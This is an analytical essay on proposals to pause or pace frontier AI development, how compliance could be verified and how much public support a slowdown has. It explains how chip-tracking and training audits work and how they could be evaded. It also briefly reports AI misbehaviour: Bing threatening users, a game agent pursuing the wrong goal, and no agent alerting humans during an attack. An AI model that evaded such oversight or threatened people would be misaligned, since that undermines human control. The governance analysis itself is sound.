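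If a pause banned new training but let companies use the models they had already built, the leaders would keep a private advantage that nobody else was allowed to match. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its version of a general capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. OpenAI has an unreleased model too.

Outsiders would struggle to judge how large that advantage was. Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on the company and a few evaluators.

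Barnett thinks that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades might take a global police state, because the pause would have to restrict more and more people as AI gets cheaper to build. At the rates in the overhang example, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in two years and less than $4,000 in five if algorithms keep improving. If only chips improved, the cost would still fall to about $27 million in five years. Stopping algorithmic progress would mean controlling what researchers study and publish, which is much more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

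Supporters of a pause can answer with Katzke and Futerman's warning that winning a race would also concentrate power. This answer is convincing for a short pause, because only a few companies can afford frontier training and governments already know who they are. It is less convincing for a pause lasting decades, which could create permanent surveillance powers to prevent a danger that might never arise.

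### Which objections apply to every pause?

Good design can't remove two of the drawbacks of a pause. Any halt keeps researchers from studying stronger models, and any delay to AI that would have saved lives means more people die. Both drawbacks grow with time, so they are stronger reasons against a long pause than a short one.

The other objections depend on how the pause is designed. A pause causes a large jump in capabilities if research continues at full speed and the limits end all at once. It gives less careful developers the lead if they stay outside it, and it may become permanent if nobody has said what would end it. It entrenches the leading companies if they can keep using secret models that others are not allowed to build.

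Critics reply that governments won't enact the ideal version. They expect a real pause to leave out chip development, contain loopholes and end abruptly when political support runs out. It is therefore fair to judge a pause by what legislators are likely to pass. But development without a pause should be judged just as realistically, because it will also take place under flawed rules, among companies that don't trust one another.

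Some of the remedies also conflict. Restricting research reduces overhang but requires closer surveillance of researchers. A fixed end date guards against a permanent ban but encourages companies to spend the pause preparing to race. These conflicts are manageable for a year or two, while frontier training still needs enormous data centres. They get harder to manage as training becomes cheaper and a pause has to stop more people.

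## What slowdowns have been proposed, and could anyone check compliance?

The drawbacks of a pause depend heavily on its terms, and the best-known proposals differ on almost all of them. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 and a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Employees of frontier companies followed with *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and Amodei with his plan in September. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety non-profit, published in November 2025.

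| Proposal | What it limits | Whom it binds | What ends it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | Six months or more | No method given |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No method given |
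| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research leading towards superintelligence | Countries that join, led by the United States and China | Development can continue without catastrophic risk | Chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody | Does not apply | Requests tools for this purpose |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Growth of capabilities, by an amount still to be agreed | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then other countries | No fixed end, but Amodei hopes to gain a year or two | Evaluators inside each company |

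### What the three statements asked for

The signatories of the 2023 letter asked all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. They also wanted the pause to be verifiable, but OpenAI had not revealed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders had no clear threshold for checking compliance. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

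The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. This would ban an outcome, and a developer may not know that a training run will produce superintelligence until the run is over. An enforceable ban would therefore have to cover something easier to recognise, such as training runs above a certain size.

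The signatories of the July 2026 statement asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" where AI does the research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", which leaves open whether anyone should use that option. This is milder than the statement's reputation. For example, the political scientist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, describes it as a call on Washington to back an international slowdown.

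Someone who opposed any slowdown today could have signed the statement, which may explain why Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all did. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September and proposed actually slowing down, in three steps:

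1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to how anyone would verify it.

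Anthropic unilaterally adopted only the first of the three steps. The other two need partners, and Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He did not say how much slower progress should be.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

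In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4, if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumes that the legal wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

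The effects are modest because a company can continue its research with its previous AI model during the wait, so it loses only the extra help the new one would have given. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining has an effect of just 2 to 3 days for the same reason, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was almost speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add a total delay of twelve weeks at most.

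Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree about policy largely because Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, while Amodei expects good choices to make the risk very small.

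### What the other leaders endorsed, and what followed

Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators, while Musk replied, "Dario is right." Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman soon added that pacing did not mean stopping and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress. He accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

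Since then OpenAI has mostly made further proposals. Altman has described to employees three ideas that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get all developers to agree on how to slow down together. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that frontier developers set shared thresholds tied to specific milestones in their ability to understand and monitor their models, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI首席科学家预警：AI研发明年或加速突破，呼吁行业共同设限* (2026).

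Eight days later Altman called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as confidence in safety grew and people became more capable. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, noted the irony of this warning coming from the head of one of the largest AI laboratories. Altman also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

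A limit on how intelligent AI can be relative to people would be hard to apply, because AI models are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Companies would have to agree on which abilities count, and each would have an incentive to choose tests that made its own models look safe.

Anthropic has done the most since September. It has brought in evaluators, started its waiting period and delayed a training run. SpaceX, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed a voluntary accord with the White House. But Altman was still asking for common limits at the end of November, eleven weeks after the leaders had agreed in principle.

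### Why rivals can't simply sign an agreement

American competition law is one obstacle to companies agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading AI companies promised one another to delay their next models, customers would get weaker products than competition would have produced, which is the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. Companies that lose a private lawsuit under the act can owe three times the damage they caused.

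Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court replied that only Congress could decide whether competition was bad for safety. Courts also have reason to suspect agreements between competitors, because companies can use them to hold back technology that protects people. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution.

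The law allows some restraint. Companies can usually share safety research, and American courts treat similar behaviour by companies as illegal only if they agreed to it. The conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model could therefore be lawful if each company watched the others and made its own decision. Public appeals to rivals are riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, of using remarks on a call with investors to invite its competitor to collude.

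A law that set the same limit for everyone would solve the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Congress could also exempt agreements on the pace of AI development from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Companies could certainly abuse a broad exemption by discussing prices or ways to exclude newcomers and describing it all as safety. Exempting only specific limits and having officials present at the talks would be safer.

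### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding.

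The Accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
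| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

None of these five promises limits the growth of capabilities. A company could meet every deadline while training the most powerful model it could afford, and none of the promises commits it to stop if the auditor finds something wrong. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

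The audits also have weaknesses. Stan notes that they have no deadline, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but her question is fair. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and after Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect audit firms. The Accord's auditors could still help a government that later wanted to limit development, because they would already know something about each company.

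### Finding the chips

A real limit would need stronger checks. Hardware is the easiest thing to look for, since frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves around 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

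| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

A 45-megawatt site uses more electricity than 30,000 American homes. Satellites can spot its cooling equipment and power lines, and its electricity supplier will know about it. But 320 chips fit in 40 servers, which would be easy to hide in an ordinary warehouse. Newer chips each do more work, so a hidden site could be even smaller.

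To enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, governments would have to track the chips. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so governments could register each chip as it left the factory. The draft treaty would require countries to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under monitoring. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, which is probably too slow to be worth attempting.

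Chips sold before registration began are harder to trace, and smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China despite export controls. Someone could also train a model on many small clusters connected over the internet. Training would be slower, but twenty hidden clusters of 16 chips would have as much raw computing power as the 320 chips in the table.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The location of a data centre doesn't show whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Governments can require developers to report large training runs. The European Union, for example, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations. These reports only help guard against cheating if someone can check them.

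In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings it used. An inspector would choose a stretch of training at random, rerun it from one snapshot and see whether the result matched the next snapshot. If it didn't, the developer had not trained the model as it reported.

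Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the recorded work instead of all of it. Suppose a company falsifies the records for 5 per cent of its chips' working time. The chance that a randomly chosen record is accurate is 0.95, so the chance that 59 records are all accurate is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Checking 59 records would therefore catch the company about 95 per cent of the time. If it falsified only 1 per cent, inspectors would need to check 299 records for the same chance of catching it. This works only for chips that the inspectors know about.

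This kind of check misses training runs below the threshold. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a limit at that level would not have applied to them. The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower, at 10²⁴. But if algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, about sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's runs of 10²⁶ in about two and a half years.

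The treaty's drafters therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Such a ban is much harder to verify, because testing a better algorithm may use a tiny fraction of the computing power of a full training run, and the resulting idea can be short enough to send in an email.

Lifland favours capping the total computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would limit small experiments as well as large ones. Inspectors could count chips more easily than judge whether a model was safe enough for development to continue. But they would still have to distinguish research from ordinary business, which would be difficult because reinforcement learning consists largely of a model producing answers, much as it does for customers. A company could disguise research as ordinary business unless inspectors could see how the answers were used.

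### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Evaluators inside a company could detect activity that counting chips would not reveal. With an employee's access, they could read research plans, ask engineers what they were working on, and notice if a team was using a new model during its waiting period. This is probably the best available check on algorithmic research, but it works only if companies let evaluators in and the evaluators can keep up with thousands of AI agents.

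Evaluators also need some power to act on what they find. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A private evaluator such as METR can publish a critical report, but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

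Amodei's proposed law would supply some of that force by letting the government block dangerous models. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence, even if they have followed the law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that ignored an evaluator's warning might then have to defend that decision in court.

Inspectors also see only what a company shows them, but a whistleblower can reveal what it has hidden. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in a secret Soviet biological weapons programme, described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. California's AI safety law protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. More than a thousand employees have signed a public statement about the pace of development, which suggests that a company would struggle to hide a large project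 from its own staff.

Whistleblowing is less useful against a small project whose members all support it, or in a country that imprisons whistleblowers. Automation may also weaken this check, because fewer people will know what a company is working on if AI agents do most of the research. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human during the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Letting a citizens' assembly set the pace

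Even accurate inspections won't reassure a rival that distrusts the inspectors. Landemore, who wrote her essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, says evaluators hired by the companies and using the companies' own definitions of risk cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. She and Tang see the race as a trust dilemma, and they think trust requires both verification and a witness all sides find credible.

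They propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Such assemblies usually consist of ordinary people chosen by lottery, who hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, a citizens' assembly met over five weekends and recommended a much more liberal law. About two-thirds of voters then approved the change.

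An assembly has a clear advantage over the other arrangements because its members wouldn't own AI companies or need to win an election. They might also be better placed than engineers to decide how much risk to accept for faster medical progress, which is largely a question of values. But somebody would have to choose their expert advisers, and the companies hold most of the relevant information. Beijing also might not let randomly chosen Chinese citizens take part freely.

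The Irish assembly worked within a state that could hold a referendum and change the law. A global assembly would have no such state to carry out its decisions, so the United States and China would have to agree to respect them. The Toda Peace Institute prefers a process in the UN General Assembly that would design checks for periods of low trust, and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. This body would face the same difficulty, since the countries it most needs to restrain would have to give it that authority.

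## How many people want AI slowed, and how firmly?

Governments are more likely to limit AI development if voters want them to. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults thought so, in a survey of 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September 2026. Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

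Three polls from earlier in the year gave similar results: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a Blue Rose Research survey of 6,594 people (2026), and a YouGov poll for The Economist (2026).

| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
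| Blue Rose Research, March | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| YouGov, May to June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The attack on Hugging Face in July and the company leaders' appeals in September may have changed opinion slightly, but these polls handle undecided people too differently to show it. Almost everyone in the September poll picked one of the three main answers, whereas up to a sixth of people in the earlier polls did not. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a lower figure in mid-September, with half of voters saying that AI was moving too fast.

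Opinion may be dividing along party lines. In YouGov's poll, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's later poll, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. Trump rejected a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him, but the wider gap could also come from differences in the pollsters' methods.

### From "too fast" to "ban"

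People who think AI is moving too fast might want a short delay, stricter rules or a complete halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans in a September poll wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Support for stopping looks stronger in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It reports that 64 per cent of American adults think superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute sponsored the survey and called for a ban on superintelligence in the same month.

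The 64 per cent combines two positions. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, 30 per cent said superhuman AI should never be developed. The remaining 34 per cent, approximately, would accept it once it was proven safe.

The pollsters first had to explain superhuman AI to the 2,000 respondents. They gave a fairly balanced description, saying that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. But many respondents were probably forming an opinion on the spot.

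Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. In the same survey, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe. At least 37 per cent must have supported both, which makes sense only if they wanted the slow development to come after the pause. Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach, so some must have supported both. Many respondents seem to have been expressing a general mood rather than choosing a policy.

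Making people choose between two policies gives a better idea of how firm their support is. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) did this with 1,007 likely voters in June. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is close to a conditional pause. The pollsters offered it against two different alternatives, and did the same with a ban on local data centres:

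| Ban on offer | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| No local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for the ban on more powerful AI is 42 percentage points lower when the alternative is strict rules rather than no rules. So about two-thirds of voters would accept a pause if they saw it as the only protection available, but only about a fifth prefer it to safety standards.

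The comparison may be a little unfair to the ban. The standards on offer included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Voters might have chosen differently if they had doubted the guardrails would work. The sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, also matters. AI Impacts, a research group, describes it as a pro-caution advocacy organisation, and the institute's report presents mandatory standards as the position that most voters share.

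In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. This figure may overstate support for a conditional pause, because respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The statement also did not specify who would decide whether a company had demonstrated control. And many voters may think that AI smarter than humans is still far off, so they could agree with the statement and still want next year's models to be better than this year's.

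The highest recent figure for a pause comes from a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in September 2026 that 68 per cent supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, while 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats and 63 per cent among Republicans. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

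The 68 per cent figure is close to the 63 per cent who chose a temporary ban over no regulation, and probably means something similar. Voters could support or oppose the bill, but could not choose strict standards as an alternative. They also had to give a single answer on a temporary pause and a permanent ban, though they may have favoured only one.

### The argument over the 2023 pause question

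Pollsters have argued about the wording of pause questions since the first open letter. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for one because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine per cent supported the pause and 13 per cent opposed it.

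Critics objected that the question named prominent supporters of a pause without mentioning that anyone opposed it. YouGov then tested this by splitting a new sample into three groups. Support was 58 per cent among people who got no introduction, 61 per cent among those who heard about the supporters, and 60 per cent among those who heard from both sides. Naming the supporters seems to have added about three points.

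Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also repeated the question that April, with 2,444 adults. Its version said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and gave the view of others who disagreed. It found that 51 per cent supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed it. Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support.

Wording probably explains only part of the difference, because Rethink Priorities also recruited its respondents from a different online panel. YouGov's figure fell from 69 to 61 per cent between its two polls even among people who were still told about the supporters, so the result can change by eight points for reasons other than that sentence. The critics were right that the original question was one-sided, but this made much less difference than they feared. In every version, at least twice as many people supported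 a pause as opposed it.

Mentioning a letter's famous supporters in the question thus affected poll results far less in 2023 than the choice of alternatives did in 2026. A reader of a new poll on a pause should first check what other options respondents had.

Rethink Priorities also found that support for a pause didn't reflect much daily anxiety. In the same 2023 survey, 72 per cent said they worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject might produce "pseudo-opinions", which people make up only because they were asked.

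Feelings about AI have become stronger since then. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans said they were worried about AI in August 2026. The share who said they were angry about it had risen from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent. Angry people are more likely to vote on an issue or complain to a politician about it, so the rise in anger could matter more than a small change in the number who think AI is moving too fast.

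### Does mentioning China change the answer?

The main American argument against a pause is that China would take the lead, so a good poll on support for one would mention that risk. An AI Policy Institute poll from June 2024 came fairly close to doing this. According to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over racing to outpace China.

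However, the wording made caution easy to choose. The careful approach involved preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could exploit, so it also sounded like the tougher policy on national security. Voters weren't asked whether they would still want to slow down if it meant China built the most powerful AI first.

In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, people rated the importance of each government priority separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Most Americans therefore don't share the Trump administration's emphasis on staying ahead. But respondents could call both aims important without choosing between them. A better test would put the same pause question to two random groups and tell only one of them that China might not stop.

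These polls are all American, and a pause that included China would also depend on opinion elsewhere. GovAI found that agreement with the statement that AI "requires careful management" rose in Europe between 2017 and 2023. Agreeing with that statement is much weaker than wanting AI slowed, since a government can manage a technology carefully while developing it as fast as possible. The polls also don't measure what people in China want, and whatever they want, the Chinese government doesn't have to win a competitive election.

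### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

Accounts of the midterm elections differ sharply on how much voters cared about AI. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue.

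Both results could be accurate. If Cygnal asked for the main reason behind a vote, voters would have had to rank AI above the cost of living and their opinion of Trump. In an exit poll that lets voters call several issues important, they could choose AI without ranking it above anything else. Voters may also think of a data centre as a local building that uses land and electricity, and not as part of AI policy.

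Data centres were unpopular. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports large majorities against data centres among people who voted in November. Opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all previously held by Republicans.

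It is harder to show that the issue changed who won. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by press time had records in favour of accelerating AI. But Republicans in Congress mostly support data centres, so most Republican losers would have such records even if no voter cared about the issue. Newsweek doesn't make the more useful comparison, with AI-sceptical Republicans in similarly competitive seats.

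The Senate race in South Carolina is a better example of a candidate using AI to attack an opponent. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, unseated a Republican who had received $4.5 million from the AI industry. In her advertisements, she accused the senator of caring more about Trump's data centre than about voters' living costs. The attack linked AI to household bills and corruption, so voters could agree with it without having any opinion about superintelligence. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the industry's well-funded political groups struggled to win races, which suggests that money alone doesn't explain why there is no pause.

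### Why majority support has not produced a pause

Politicians can respond to public unease about AI by backing limits on data centres instead of a pause. These limits are popular, easy to understand and have supporters in both parties. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding Sanders's proposal. Several had taken tough positions on data centres instead. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on building new data centres.

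A moratorium on data centres is a different policy from a pause in AI development. If one town rejects a data centre, the company can build it in another, and developers can keep training stronger models on the chips they already have. Even a national moratorium would not stop research on better algorithms. Voters who want AI slowed could therefore block a local data centre and see little change in the pace of frontier development.

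Politicians could also respond with mandatory standards. Most voters prefer these to a ban, so promising strict testing is closer to majority opinion than promising a pause. Buchanan's respondents put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. This doesn't suggest that they want AI development halted, since people who want tougher rules for drug companies still want new drugs.

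Elections also gave voters little choice between the parties on AI safety. Newsweek rated every member of Congress and found that the average Republican and the average Democrat held similar views on AI safety and regulation, and differed clearly only on data centres. Voters don't see much difference either. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. If neither party expects to gain an advantage from the issue, neither has much reason to spend time on it.

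That could change, because 74 per cent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected AI to become a more important political issue. Trump is also vulnerable on the issue, since 67 per cent of adults disapprove of how he has handled AI. But when Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get in Congress.

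Democrats won control of Congress in November but don't take over until January 2027, so nobody knows yet how they will use it. Even if they passed a pause, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Many Republicans would have to vote for a policy Trump has rejected, on an issue that hardly any voters named as their main reason for voting.

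## Does support for a pause follow perceived capability or perceived misalignment?

Polls measure how many people want AI slowed, but few measure what those people fear. Two beliefs could explain their support: perceived capability, which is how powerful they believe AI is or will soon be, and perceived misalignment, which is how likely they think AI is to act against human intentions. One hypothesis is that perceived capability matters more, so a model that does something astonishing would increase support for a pause more than a model that misbehaves.

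If support for a pause follows perceived capability, better alignment would do little to reassure the public, because people would still worry about how such powerful systems could affect their jobs or be misused. If support follows perceived misalignment, it could fade as soon as AI systems seemed aligned.

### Why capability might matter more

Few people are frightened when a weak system misbehaves. One game-playing agent, trained to reach a coin, ignored the coin when it was moved and ran to where it used to be. The agent was misaligned, but nobody called for a moratorium over it. People have many reasons to want a slowdown when a system is powerful, even if it does exactly what it is told. It could take their jobs, help a terrorist build a weapon, or give its owners power over everyone else. Of the usual fears about powerful AI, only loss of control requires much belief in misalignment.

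Public complaints about AI fit this. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) lists worries about jobs, electricity prices, the rich getting richer and damage to the environment. None of these worries depends on AI being misaligned, and those about electricity and the environment don't depend on it being powerful either, since a data centre uses as much power whether or not its models are useful. Some people who want AI slowed may therefore believe neither that it is powerful nor that it is misaligned.

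The timing of the 2023 debate is also consistent with support following perceived capability. The Future of Life Institute's letter appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and it called for a pause on training more powerful systems. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened and insulted users the month before. That drew plenty of press coverage but no campaign on the same scale, although it may have made one more likely.

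### An illustration with invented numbers

Let c stand for perceived capability and m for perceived misalignment, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that

concern = 0.3c + cm.

The term 0.3c represents worries that depend only on how powerful a system is, such as job loss and misuse. Worry about loss of control is represented by cm, because losing control requires a system that is both powerful and misaligned.

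| Situation | c | m | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 |
| Perceived misalignment doubles | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09 |
| Perceived capability rises to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 |
| Both change | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 |

The table overstates the relative effect of capability, because capability rises fivefold while misalignment only doubles. But even with equal increases, capability has the larger effect. Doubling capability (c) would raise concern to 0.12, compared with 0.09 for doubling misalignment (m), because c appears in both terms and m in only one.

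Even in this formula, capability doesn't always matter more. A small increase in c raises concern by 0.3 + m times that amount, and the same increase in m raises it by c times that amount. Misalignment therefore has the larger effect once c is above 0.3 + m, which is 0.6 in this example. People who think AI is weak would respond mainly to news about its power until they were convinced it was powerful, and then more to news about its behaviour.

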